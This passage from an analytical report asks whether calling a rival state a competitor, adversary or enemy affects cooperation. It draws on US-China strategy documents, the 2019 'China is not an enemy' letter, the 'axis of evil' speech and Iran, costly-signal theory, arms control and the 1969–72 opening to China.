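# Competitor, Adversary or Enemy: How Officials Label a Rival State and Whether the Label Affects Cooperation

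## What the labels mean and where officials use them

Officials describe other states as partners, competitors, rivals, adversaries or enemies in laws, published strategies, speeches and summaries of meetings. A label applies to the other state as a whole, unlike a complaint about a single act, such as a spying case or a tariff. People who work on foreign policy disagree about whether the choice of label matters, including whether it changes what the two states can do together. Some think a hostile word closes off talks and agreements that would benefit both states. Others think that officials pick the word to match a policy they have already settled on, or that a mild word for a hostile state leaves the public unprepared.

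American officials currently describe China differently in different documents. The Trump administration released the *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), which sets out the president's aims abroad, on 4 December 2025, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The strategy contains the phrases "near-peers", "strategic competition" and "any single competitor nation", but does not use the term "strategic competitor" for China, as the Pentagon did in 2018 and 2022. The Commerce Department still listed China as a "foreign adversary", along with Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, in the August 2026 text of *Determination of foreign adversaries* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

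### The Cold War, arms control and US-China relations today

The Cold War was a contest between the United States and the Soviet Union that lasted about 45 years and ended with the Soviet collapse in 1991. The two states never fought each other directly, but they armed for war, backed opposite sides in wars elsewhere and built enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other. American policy had harder and softer phases. *Understanding National Security Strategies Through Time*, by Chin, Skinner and Yoo, mentions NSC-68, a 1950 paper that called for a major arms build-up, and the détente, or easing of tension, that Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger pursued later. Ronald Reagan described his goal as "We win, they lose". By 1985 he believed that his military build-up let him negotiate from strength, and he opened talks on reducing nuclear arms.

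Arms control means that states that may fight each other agree on limits or rules for their weapons. Both sides usually keep their weapons but accept restrictions on number, type or use, often verified by inspections or satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union set up an emergency line between their capitals in 1963, capped their long-range missile launchers in 1972 and agreed in 1987 to scrap a whole class of land-based missiles. States make such agreements with governments they distrust and seldom need them with allies, so arms control is a good place to look for any effect of hostile labels.

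China reopened its economy in 1979. The trade that followed tied it closely to the United States but also led to a long dispute over subsidies, tariffs and stolen technology. According to White House figures, China's exports to the United States have fallen from 4 percent of Chinese GDP in 2017 to slightly over 2 percent. The most dangerous dispute is over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims and the United States helps to arm. Relations between the two leaders still warmed in 2026, and in May their governments adopted a shared phrase, "constructive strategic stability", which they define differently. On 19 November, according to The Cipher Brief's *America Needs a New National Security Act* (2026), the American, Chinese and Russian leaders sat at one table for the first time, in Shenzhen, and agreed among other things to talk about nuclear risk.

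### What each word implies

These labels have no single authoritative definition. Poast (2020), in *Competitors, Adversaries, or Enemies?*, distinguishes them by what they imply about compromise. He borrows from the Canadian academic and politician Michael Ignatieff the idea that one wants to defeat an adversary but has to destroy an enemy. Compromise with an adversary is therefore possible and even desirable, while critics can dismiss compromise with an enemy as appeasement. Ignatieff was writing about democratic politics. In a passage quoted in UnHerd's *Has Brexit made enemies of us all* (2019), he says that adversaries "will accept the verdict of a fair fight" and that trust between enemies is impossible. The distinction applies only partly to states, since no voters or umpire decide contests between them.

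| Label | What it implies about the other state's aims | How the contest can end |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | It shares enough of one's own aims to work on them jointly | There is no overall contest; the two settle disputes as they come up |
| Competitor | It wants to outdo one's own state, within a relationship that both expect to continue | It need not end; the lead can change hands |
| Rival | Nothing fixed; this is the neutral word | In any of the ways listed here |
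| Adversary | It works against one's own interests or security, short of war | Through bargains, a long stand-off, or one side giving way |
| Enemy | It is a threat that one's own state must defeat | Through defeat or surrender |

Scholars of war use "rival" more strictly than the table does. Poast traces the idea to Gary Goertz and Paul Diehl, who in the 1990s looked for pairs of states that fought repeatedly within a set number of years. Their rule excludes two states that have an arms race but never fight. William Thompson and his co-authors instead used diplomatic histories and news reports to identify when decision-makers on both sides saw each other as both competitors and enemies. For Thompson, competitors are states "in the same league", and they can be friends, as the United States and Japan were during their economic contest of the 1980s. Enemies are states that look militarily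 threatening, and they can be much weaker, as North Korea is.

In *Closing the Gap Between Threat and Rival*, Echevarria (2026), a professor at the US Army War College, defines a threat as capability combined with intention, and a rival as a threat with a history of hostile behaviour. An earlier essay by Echevarria (2026) attributes roughly 80 percent of history's wars to such rivals and puts the odds that a rivalry ends peacefully at only slightly better than even. Where no scholar is named, "rival" in this report means the other state in a contest, whatever its opponents call it.

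"Adversary" causes the most confusion. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021), it means a party "potentially hostile to a friendly party" against which the use of force "may be envisaged". Miles Yu of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, uses the word much more strongly in *China Not a Competitor, but America's Top Adversary*. He argues that "competitor" assumes that China accepts common rules and other states' right to succeed, whereas an adversary seeks to destroy its rival. Ignatieff attributed that aim only to enemies. Poast and Yu both call China an adversary, but Poast uses the word in a sense that leaves room for bargains, while Yu's sense leaves little. Because speakers differ in this way, it is safer to compare one office's words at two dates than to compare two speakers.

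"Enemy" has the clearest legal meaning. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 (reproduced on GovInfo) defines an enemy by residence in, or business with, a nation "with which the United States is at war". Richard Fadden, a former Canadian national security adviser, used similar reasoning in testimony to a parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca). He said China was not an enemy because Canada was not at war with it, but that it was far more than a competitor, and he wanted the government to call it a "strategic adversary".

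### Where labels appear, and who writes them

Labels bind most firmly in statutes and regulations. Removing a label from a statute takes another act of Congress. Departments write regulations under powers that a statute or a presidential order gives them. A label in either place can change what private firms may lawfully do, but its scope is limited. The commerce secretary's list of foreign adversaries, for example, applies "solely" for the purposes of one executive order and the rules made under it. The secretary can revise the list with immediate effect and without public comment, so the regulation constrains companies more than it constrains the secretary.

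A 1986 law requires each president to send Congress a National Security Strategy. Staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy office, usually draft it. The defence secretary issues a National Defense Strategy, which by law should support the president's. Pentagon drafters must also use the department's dictionary as their primary source for terms in policy and strategy papers. The strategies guide plans and budgets, but Chin and colleagues note that presidents may ignore their own.

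A prepared speech has no legal force. Speechwriters draft it, other offices comment on the draft, and opponents can quote it back at the leader who gave it. Some speeches still make major commitments. In his 1980 State of the Union address, Jimmy Carter committed the United States to defending its interests in the Persian Gulf, by force if necessary. Officials also use speechwriters' terms in strategy documents. Jeremy Rosner, a speechwriter on Bill Clinton's National Security Council, coined "enlargement" for the aim of adding to the community of capitalist democracies, and in 1994 the White House put the word in the title of its national strategy.

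Readouts rank below speeches. A readout is a government's published summary of a meeting with another government. Each side writes its own, so two readouts of the same meeting can differ, and neither commits the other side.

Labels are least binding in off-hand remarks, which nobody drafts and a spokesperson can take back the same day. Politicians are wary of using the labels even then. In the 2020 vice-presidential debate, the moderator, Susan Page, asked whether China was a competitor, an adversary or an enemy, and neither Mike Pence nor Kamala Harris answered directly. Fadden recalled a Canadian prime minister who also declined to say whether China was a strategic adversary.

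This order reflects how hard a label is to disown, not how much influence it has. For example, a president's casual remark may reach far more people than a regulation does. Classified guidance is hard to place in this order because it can direct officials closely while the public learns of it only through leaks.

### Four uses of a label

Officials use a label to describe the rival, send it a signal, win support and money at home, and instruct their own bureaucracy. Poast thinks the word an administration chooses probably reflects how it sees the rival's intentions.

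A signal is a message meant for the rival. Bonny Lin and Brian Hart read the January 2026 defence strategy this way in *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The strategy's drafters disclaimed any wish to "strangle or humiliate" China, a kind of reassurance that American officials had previously given Chinese counterparts in private. Lin and Hart think the Pentagon muted its wording to leave Donald Trump more options before a planned visit to China. The drafters also told Beijing how the contest might end, offering "a decent peace" that China could "accept and live under", in a passage quoted by the German broadcaster DW. Actions can send the same kind of signal. Joseph Nye, who shaped the Pentagon's Asia policy in 1995, later explained that military containment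 "would confirm China as an enemy".

Officials also use labels to win arguments at home. In 1977 Samuel Huntington led a study of the Soviet-American balance for the new Carter administration. Chin and colleagues cite an account in which Huntington and other early contributors hoped to "scare the Carter administration into greater respect for the Soviet menace". Yu claims more broadly that words shape budgets, alliances and public expectations.

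Strategy documents are also meant to direct a national security bureaucracy that Chin and colleagues call sometimes resistant. They fail to do this if their wording is vague. A contributor to War Room, a US Army War College publication, complained that the military had no shared definition of "competition" and warned that agencies acting on their own readings of such a term work toward different ends and waste resources.

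A label that suits one of these purposes can undermine another. While Trump's officials were negotiating with Beijing over trade in autumn 2025, internal debates about China reportedly delayed the security and defence strategies, according to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*. Both were published with mild wording. Yet classified Pentagon guidance from March 2025 had reportedly named China the department's "sole pacing threat", meaning the opponent against which planners measure their own forces.

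The wording shifted again in August 2026. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which Congress requires and which guides federally funded research, refers repeatedly to "potential adversaries" who steal American technology and contest American leadership. Those passages name no country, which presumably made the phrase more acceptable while Trump was courting Xi Jinping. Brookings' *How China reads the 2025 US National Security Strategy* reports that Chinese analysts see a conflict between Trump's signals and the annual defence legislation, and that most regard the omission of "strategic competitor" as a change of rhetoric more than of substance.

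### Room for cooperation

Two states have room for cooperation to the extent that they hold talks, reach agreements, allow exchanges, and maintain existing agreements, all of which an outsider can check.

The four parts of cooperation often do not occur together. Trump met the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un in 2018 and 2019, but they made no progress towards an agreement on North Korea's nuclear weapons. Barack Obama signed a deal restricting Iran's nuclear programme, but the first Trump administration abandoned it. Exchanges can be lopsided. Yu counts 265,919 Chinese students in the United States in 2024–25, compared with about 800 Americans in China the year before. Exchanges also include contacts between armed forces, which the first Trump administration restricted and the Pentagon proposed to widen in its 2026 defence strategy. A hostile label might block one of the four parts without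 affecting the others, since a leader who finds it too risky to sign a treaty may still be happy for the generals to talk.

### Three ways a label and cooperation can be connected

When officials adopt a harsher word for a rival and arms talks then stop, the word may have caused the break by angering the other government, triggering legal controls or making compromise politically harder at home. Or leaders may have already decided to pull back and chosen a word to match, or something else, such as an invasion, may have caused both changes. The table gives the expected dates in each case for two imaginary states, Arland and Borland, which hold regular arms talks.

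| Pattern | 10 January | 2 March | 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label first | Arland's new strategy has "adversary" in place of "competitor" | Borland's foreign minister objects to the word | Borland suspends the talks; nothing else has changed |
| Policy first | Arland's cabinet secretly decides to leave the talks | Arland publishes "adversary" | Arland leaves the talks |
| Third cause | Borland invades a neighbour | Arland publishes "adversary" and suspends the talks | The talks remain suspended |

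The secret cabinet decision is hard to account for because an outsider who never sees the minutes knows only that the label appeared in March and the talks ended in April, and will probably blame the label. Dates can rule out some explanations, but choosing among the rest requires records of what officials had decided, or at least a rival who says why it walked away.

It is also hard to tell whether a change in wording came before or after a change in relations, because officials start writing these documents long before they publish them. A draft of the 2026 defence strategy was reportedly circulating by late September 2025, during trade talks with China. The Pentagon released the final text on 23 January 2026, ahead of a presidential visit then expected in April. The softer wording therefore came after the trade talks had begun but before the expected visit. Outside events can also intervene,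 as when Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 forced the Biden administration to delay and rewrite its defence strategy. The most useful cases for judging whether the label affects cooperation are those in which the word changed and cooperation continued, or cooperation collapsed while the word stayed the same.

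## The view that a hostile label makes cooperation harder

People who think hostile labels do damage usually describe a chain of effects. Officials who have settled on a hostile word for a rival start to assume the worst about its ambiguous acts. The rival notices and hardens its own policy, which seems to confirm the label. Meanwhile, politicians who have told voters that the rival is dangerous look weak if they bargain with it. Scholars have written about every part of this chain, but mostly about beliefs and behaviour in general and only occasionally about words, so their arguments for it are stronger than their tests of it.

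### How officials read unclear acts

Boulding (1959), in *National images and international systems*, argued that people act on how the world appears to them. A government therefore reacts to its image of another nation's hostility, which may differ greatly from the actual hostility. He called the national image "the last great stronghold of unsophistication" because people sort nations into good and bad and assume that the enemy is bad in every respect.

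An enemy image, as the political scientist Ole Holsti and others use the term, is a fixed conviction that a rival is hostile. It makes even the rival's friendly acts look like tricks, so someone who holds it can hardly learn that it is wrong. For *The belief system and national images* (1962), Holsti looked for an enemy image in the public statements about the Soviet Union of John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Dulles's overall opinion of the Soviet Union stayed just as low in periods when he judged its behaviour to be less hostile, and he attributed the milder behaviour to Soviet weakness. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its army by 1.2 million men, Dulles said he would rather have them on guard duty than making atomic bombs.

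Holsti studied a belief, however, and Dulles held it before he had any official vocabulary to defend. The label view also requires that the word itself creates or hardens the image in the people who have to use it. A looser version has some laboratory support. In the experiment in *Images and policy preferences*, subjects primed to see a hostile relationship chose more conflictual policies in a simulated crisis.

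Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation that he helped to organise in the 2010s. The US military funded it, and American and Chinese teams played out a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines. The Americans moved an aircraft carrier away from the area to reassure Beijing, but this alarmed the Chinese team because the carrier could still launch attacks from its new position and was harder to hit. Swaine thinks the danger that a move meant to reassure will cause alarm grows when each side sees the other mainly as a strategic competitor. One exercise cannot establish that, since the dispute and the carrier's aircraft might have worried the Chinese team whatever the two governments called each other.

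RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has studied the same problem historically. *Stabilizing Great-Power Rivalries* (Mazarr, Charap and colleagues, 2021) argues that how far a policy steadies or unsettles a rivalry depends on the other side's perceptions. Labels could plausibly matter by shaping those perceptions. But a statistical analysis of two centuries of rivalries in the same study found no variable that consistently predicted which ones would end in war.

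### How the rival answers

Boulding was reworking a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who described arms races with two equations. Let x be the arms of the imaginary Arland and y those of Borland:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are how fast the two states arm. The terms ky and lx are each state's reaction to the other's arms, and ax and by are the burden of paying for its own. The constants g and h are grievances, which would lead a state to arm even if its neighbour had no weapons. In Boulding's amended version, Arland reacts to its image of Borland, so y should be the hostility that Arland perceives.

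Suppose that k and l are 1, a and b are 2, and both grievances are 3. Both states then settle at 3 units of arms. If Arland's president calls Borland an enemy and Borland's grievance, h, doubles to 6, Borland settles at 5 units and Arland at 4. Arland's own grievance has not changed, but it is reacting to a better-armed neighbour. If h stayed at 3, both states would stay at 3 units, so the example depends on the assumption that a label can change a grievance, which the label view has to prove.

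Alexander Wendt, an American political scientist, gave the fullest account of how two states come to be enemies in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999). Many scholars had concluded that states must fear each other because no government stands above them, a condition called anarchy. Wendt replied that anarchy can have different cultures, depending on whether states treat each other as enemies, rivals or friends. Enemies deny each other's right to exist and accept no limits on violence. Rivals may fight over territory or advantage, but each accepts the other's right to survive as a sovereign state. Friends settle disputes without force and defend each other against outsiders. Wendt had earlier pointed out that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones.

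In Wendt's theory, these roles sustain themselves. A state that believes it faces an enemy plans for the worst case, gives little weight to signs of good intentions and may strike first. The other state then has good reason to behave the same way, and both come to see their hostility as a fact of nature. On this account, an official who calls a rival an enemy would help to make it one. But Wendt's states learn from everything they do to each other, including troop movements, treaties and trade, and words are a small part of that. His theory therefore supports the claim that relationships shape cooperation much better than it supports the claim that vocabulary does.

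### Why compromise looks like weakness

The Copenhagen School, a group of security scholars, developed a more formal counterpart to Ignatieff's point that critics can dismiss a bargain with an enemy as appeasement. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the school's main idea, securitization, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A leader or official names something as a threat to the survival of the nation or of something else people value. If the audience accepts the claim, the leader can take exceptional measures that would normally meet resistance, such as secrecy, emergency powers or a ban without compensation.

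For example, a government usually buys foreign telephone equipment on price and quality. If a minister persuades parliament that the equipment endangers the country, she can ban it, but she will find it hard to trade the ban away later for lower tariffs on farm goods, because she has taken the issue out of ordinary politics, where bargaining takes place. Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, which he called desecuritization.

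Securitization succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim, so a president who calls a rival an enemy and persuades nobody has only attempted it. The theory also fits "enemy" better than "competitor", because "enemy" comes much closer to meaning a threat to survival. Most of the argument about US policy concerns labels between these two.

### The 2019 open letter

In July 2019, during Donald Trump's trade war with China, five China specialists applied this reasoning to American policy in *China is not an enemy* (2019), an open letter to Trump and Congress that The Washington Post published. The five were Taylor Fravel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the former ambassador Stapleton Roy, Swaine, the former diplomat Susan Thornton and Ezra Vogel of Harvard. About 100 people signed the letter at first, and nearly 200 had signed by early August, according to a count by Swaine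 that RAND's *Beyond Hawks and Doves* (2019) cites.

The signatories included John McLaughlin, a former acting director of the CIA, and two former US trade representatives, Carla Hills and Mickey Kantor. Thomas Pickering, a former ambassador to the United Nations, also signed, as did Joseph Nye and Robert Jervis, a leading scholar of how states misread each other.

The letter criticised China's domestic repression, broken trade commitments and more aggressive foreign policy, and called for a firm response, but it objected to Washington treating China as an enemy in every sphere. It argued that many Chinese officials wanted moderate and cooperative relations with the West, and that an adversarial American stance weakened those officials against assertive nationalists. This is the letter's most specific explanation of how hostility could make cooperation harder. The letter also warned that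 allies would resist pressure to treat China as an economic and political enemy, so the United States might isolate itself. On defence, it recommended making attacks on American allies hard to carry out instead of trying to restore American dominance up to China's borders. It also recommended more work with Beijing on crisis management.

Most of these complaints concern tariffs, decoupling and military plans, so the effect of the word cannot be separated from the effect of the policy. The letter also gives no example of a moderate in Beijing losing an argument because of American language. Talks were also still possible. Caixin's *'China is Not an Enemy,' Says Open Letter* (2019) reports that the week before the letter, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to restart trade negotiations, and the United States had promised no new tariffs for the time being.

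Cheng Li of the Brookings Institution, who signed the letter, told Caixin that the signatories might be a minority, but that China should know there was no American consensus. The Chinese foreign ministry welcomed it. Critics organised an opposing letter urging Trump to "stay the course". The journalist John Pomfret objected to the idea that treating a country as an enemy makes it one. He complained, in a passage quoted in The China Project's *Is China the enemy?*, that it was "as if China has no role to play in this drama whatsoever". The view he criticised does tend to leave out the rival's own choices, but it requires only that American words influence those choices.

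### RAND's advice on wording

Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain (2025), in *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry*, accepted much of Pomfret's point, attributing the rivalry to conflicting interests and deep mistrust rather than misunderstanding. They nevertheless thought the two governments could make it less dangerous. The first of their six general proposals was that the United States should state its aims in words that reject "absolute versions of victory" and accept the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party. The other five were trusted lines of communication between senior officials, better crisis management, agreements to limit cyber competition, acceptance of each other's nuclear deterrent, and modest joint ventures.

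On Taiwan, they gave words a larger role. They suggested that Washington could state that it does not oppose peaceful unification, and that Beijing could reaffirm that it prefers peaceful means. They thought such reassurances might be essential before practical steps, such as stronger military communications, could work. On the South China Sea, they wrote that joint statements would be credible only if both sides made commitments, kept expectations modest and followed through over time.

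RAND's page for the report now lists it as "withdrawn for further review". RAND's general notice on withdrawals mentions quality standards and "other reasons" but does not explain this case. The advice remains the three researchers' argument, but the report is no longer a current RAND publication.

The Pentagon's January 2026 defence strategy, which refers to a "decent peace", was close in spirit to what they recommended. Swaine welcomed the tone but noted that the strategy also calls for a strong defence along the island chain off China's coast, and that technology restrictions remained. Although he helped write the 2019 letter, he doesn't think softer language is enough. He wants political assurances tied to restraint that each side can verify.

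### The "axis of evil" and Iran

People who think hostile labels make cooperation harder often cite George W. Bush's speech of 29 January 2002. It is a good case because several people who were negotiating at the time have given conflicting accounts of what happened.

Iran had long opposed the Taliban, who ruled Afghanistan and sheltered al-Qaeda. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it offered to help the United States overthrow them. The American diplomat Ryan Crocker held talks with Iranian officials, who supplied a map of the Taliban's forces, according to Newser's *We Can Negotiate With Iran*. In December, Afghan factions met in Bonn to form a new government. Dobbins, a senior American official at the talks, describes the last night in *Engaging Iran*. The Northern Alliance, the main armed opposition to the Taliban, insisted on 18 of 26 ministries, and four governments pressed its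 delegate for two hours without success. Then the Iranian envoy took the delegate aside and whispered to him, and he gave way. In January, at a donors' conference in Japan, Iran pledged $500 million for reconstruction, compared with $290 million from the United States, and Iranian diplomats asked to discuss matters beyond Afghanistan.

Days later Bush told Congress that Iran "aggressively pursues these weapons and exports terror", and grouped it with Iraq and North Korea as an "axis of evil" (*House Document 107-157*). Crocker saw his Iranian counterpart in Kabul the next day. In a New Yorker account quoted in Raw Story's *Here's how David Frum may have helped cause World War III* (2020), the Iranian told him, "You completely damaged me", and said that Qassem Suleimani, who commanded Iran's forces abroad, had been considering a complete rethink of relations with America and was now in a rage.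 Crocker said that "one word in one speech changed history". Reformers in Tehran were suddenly on the defensive, and the signatories of the 2019 letter later feared the same effect on moderates in Beijing.

After Bush's "axis of evil" speech, "real cooperation effectively ceased", Crocker wrote in an article quoted in The American Conservative's *Crocker on Diplomacy With Iran and the "Axis of Evil"*. But Stephen Hadley, who served in Bush's White House, maintains in *The George W. Bush Administration* that the speech did not prevent later constructive cooperation over Afghanistan. According to *How Iran Won the Afghanistan Deal with the US in 2001* (2014), on the website of former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian, talks continued, but the Iranians had less appetite for them.

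The record of particular contacts explains much of the disagreement. The table draws on Crocker's article, Dobbins, and *US Conferred With Iran Before Iraq Invasion, Book Says* (2016), a New York Times report on the memoir of Zalmay Khalilzad, who led secret American talks with Iran in Geneva.

| Subject | Stage it had reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over the Afghan warlord Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, under house arrest in Iran | Negotiations under way when Bush spoke | Iran helped him slip back into Afghanistan |
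| Training up to 20,000 Afghan soldiers under American leadership | Iran offered in March 2002 | Washington never replied |
| American aircraft that strayed over Iran during the invasion of Iraq | Geneva talks with the Iranian ambassador, Mohammad Javad Zarif | Zarif agreed that Iran would not fire on them |
| Exchanging leaders of an Iranian opposition group in Iraq for al-Qaeda leaders in Iran | The Iranians raised it in May 2003 | Washington refused, and closed the channel that month |

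Only the Hekmatyar handover fits the simple account in which the insulted government stops cooperating. Iran kept making offers for more than a year, and Washington rejected or ignored most of them. Washington then shut the Geneva channel, citing a terrorist attack in Riyadh that it linked to al-Qaeda leaders in Iran. Crocker attended the Geneva talks, so he knew that contact had continued. He claims that it had little chance of success after the speech.

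Defenders of the speech can point to Israel's interception, on 3 January 2002, of the *Karine A*, a ship carrying fifty tons of weapons that Israeli and American officials traced to Iran. The Washington Institute, a think tank, noted that some Europeans doubted the Iranian government was involved. If the shipment had already turned the White House against Tehran, it may have led to both the phrase and the later silence. David Frum, the speechwriter widely credited with the phrase, told PBS that Bush's statements about Iran were "exactly true".

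This explains American behaviour better than Iranian behaviour. The Iranians asked for wider talks in Japan after Israel had seized the ship, and Crocker's counterpart was furious about the speech. But Crocker told these stories more than a decade later, and Bush did more in the speech than label Iran. He also threatened military action to keep the three states from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and a government might well react to that threat whatever he called it. Crocker himself pointed out in a FRONTLINE interview (2018) that Ronald Reagan made arms agreements with the Soviet Union, which he had called an evil empire.

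Fear may have pushed Iran towards cooperation. Dobbins writes that by mid-2003 Iran was grateful to the United States for removing its two main enemies in the region, and afraid of being the next target. That fear faded as American troops became bogged down in Iraq. Iran's interest in a bargain declined after 2005, when a hardline president replaced the reformist Mohammad Khatami.

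## The view that labels follow interests

People who think that labels follow interests hold that two governments cooperate when each gains more from an agreement than from going without one, and that the words they use for each other mostly reflect the state of the relationship. They would expect Iran's interest in a bargain to rise and fall with its fear of an American attack. They add that a sensible government discounts what its rival calls it, as most Chinese analysts discounted the milder American wording of 2025, because a rival gives up little by changing its wording.

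### Why a friendly word proves little

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without giving anything up, so it is weak evidence of the speaker's intentions. A costly signal is an act that a state with worse intentions would not copy because it would lose too much by doing so.

Suppose Arland thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its neighbour Borland is content with the border and a 60 percent chance that it is planning to seize a province. Borland's president then gives a speech calling Arland a partner. A content Borland would give that speech, but so would a predatory one, since it wants Arland to leave the border unguarded. Arland would hear the speech in either case, so its estimate that Borland is content stays at 40 percent.

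Borland then moves its tanks 200 kilometres back. Looking peaceful is worth 5 units to either kind of state. The withdrawal costs a content Borland 2 units, for the new barracks, but it costs a predatory Borland 9, because it also loses the chance of a surprise attack. Only the content state comes out ahead. Governments make mistakes, so suppose that 32 of the 40 content states withdraw and 6 of the 60 predatory ones do too. Arland's new estimate is

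(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.84

or 84 percent. The tanks are informative because moving them costs one kind of state more than the other. If the withdrawal were equally painful for both, Arland would learn nothing from it, however expensive it was.

The political scientist James Fearon analyzed a similar problem with threats in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. In his model, one state takes as much as it dares of something in dispute, and the other must accept the loss or fight. Fearon then let the second state announce beforehand what it would fight for. If making the announcement does not itself harm the second state, the first state takes the same amount whatever the announcement is, because a weak state and a determined one would both announce whatever kept the loss smallest.

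His main example is from July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia did fight, but German leaders had discounted the warning because a bluffing government would have given it too.

Fearon listed five common ways to make an announcement costly: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making a public promise that will hurt the leader at home if broken. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) sorted such methods into two kinds. A leader can sink costs, by paying for something now, or tie hands, by arranging to suffer later for backing down. In 1970 Robert Jervis, who later signed the 2019 letter on China, had drawn a related distinction between messages that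 a deceiver can send as easily as an honest state and behaviour that is hard to fake.

These models mostly concern threats, while the argument about labels is largely about reassurance. Kydd (2000) showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that costly signals can also reassure a mistrustful state, provided that trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Replacing "adversary" with "competitor" in a strategy document seldom involves such a risk, so a government planning an attack could do it too.

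### Arms control as cooperation between enemies

In the late 1950s most people who worked on disarmament thought that it had to wait for better relations between the superpowers, or that it would itself improve them. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that neither was necessary. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960), he pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union could both lose a war that neither had planned. If striking first gave a large advantage, each might attack out of fear that the other was about to. Both would therefore be safer if each gave up some of its capacity for surprise attack in return for the other doing the same.

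Schelling wrote that this common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith". He thought the two sides might find it hard to reach a real understanding unless they admitted their distrust, since pretending to trust each other would obscure what the agreement was for. He compared them to ancient despots who exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass. His modern equivalents included letting each side build observation posts on the other's soil. He also pointed to the halt in nuclear testing then under way. Neither side had signed a document, but each expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too.

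Schelling and Morton Halperin developed the idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In a passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they described the military relation between potential enemies as "not one of pure conflict and opposition". They wrote that such states share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, reducing the cost and risk of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. On this theory, hostility is the reason for the agreement, so a government that calls its rival an enemy is giving a reason to negotiate with it.

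In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis wrote that the fundamental postulate of arms control is that hostile states almost always share important military interests. He noted that the two sides refrained from using poison gas throughout the Second World War, although they were enemies in every legal and moral sense. This may be the best example for this view, though Jervis allowed that miscalculation may have contributed to the restraint.

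Jervis also recorded two facts that fit the theory less well. First, Americans still remembered Senator Joseph McCarthy's anti-communist campaigns, and anyone who spoke of common interests with Moscow risked sounding "soft on Communism", which would have made those interests hard to act on. Second, the greatest progress in arms control came when the Soviet system was liberalising at home, which suggests that shared danger alone had not been enough. James Cameron of King's College London goes further and argues that today's leaders should make arms control part of a broader political accommodation. Jervis's two facts count against a narrow version of the interests view, in which fear of war is enough to produce cooperation, but they don't show that cooperation also depended on the label.

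### The American opening to China, 1969–72

The opening to China is a better test of the view than arms control, because the American and Chinese governments had no habit of negotiating and had insulted each other for twenty years. They had fought in Korea. The United States had refused to recognise the communist government, cut off trade and travel, and worked to keep it out of the United Nations.

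China's relationship with the Soviet Union changed. Goh, in *Constructing the U.S. Rapprochement with China, 1961-1974*, summarises the usual account before criticising it. Moscow withdrew its technicians from China in 1960 and had closed its consulates there by 1962. In 1968 Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and Moscow claimed a right to use force to defend socialism in neighbouring communist states. Border clashes followed in 1969, with hints of a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites. Beijing needed a way to deter Moscow. Washington, worn down by the Vietnam War, hoped that friendlier relations with China would make the Soviet Union more eager to negotiate and put pressure on North Vietnam.

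The United States began changing its policy toward China before it changed its public language. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Vol. XVII, China, 1969-1972* shows that Richard Nixon ordered a review of China policy on 5 February 1969, about two weeks after taking office. In December his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, was discussing a secret channel through Pakistan with the Pakistani ambassador, according to the State Department's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*. Nixon did not publicly call the country by its own name, the People's Republic of China, until October 1970, at a dinner for the Romanian president.

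China's public language stayed hostile. In May 1970 Mao Zedong called on the people of the world to defeat the "U.S. aggressors and all their running dogs". Beijing had just cancelled a round of talks in Warsaw because American troops had invaded Cambodia. Within about a year China had invited an American table tennis team, and Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971.

Nixon met Mao on 21 February 1972. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation between Chairman Mao Zedong and President Richard Nixon* (1972), Mao joked about his own slogans. He said that people like him "sound a lot of big cannons", such as the call for the whole world to unite and defeat imperialism, but that Nixon as an individual might not be among those to be overthrown. Nixon asked why the Soviet Union kept more forces on China's border than on the border facing Western Europe. Mao answered that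 aggression between China and the United States was not a major issue at present.

The next day Nixon told Premier Zhou Enlai that friendship could not be the basis of the relationship. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation between Richard Nixon and Zhou Enlai* (1972) records that he compared an agreement to a contract, which is only as good as the parties' will to keep it. He expected Mao and Zhou to go on calling America an imperialist power in public, and he would have done the same in their position. He also offered them a secret briefing on Soviet forces facing China. This offer meant more than a friendly toast because sharing intelligence exposes what a government knows.

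The two governments issued the Shanghai Communiqué on 28 February. Each side set out its own position in it, whereas joint statements usually smooth over disagreements. The table draws on the text of the *Joint Communique between the United States and China* (1972).

| Subject | Chinese position | American position |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Firm support for the peace proposal of the communist side in the South | Support for the rival proposal it had made with the South Vietnamese government |
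| Korea | Support for North Korea's plan for unification | Close ties with South Korea, and support for its efforts to reduce tension |
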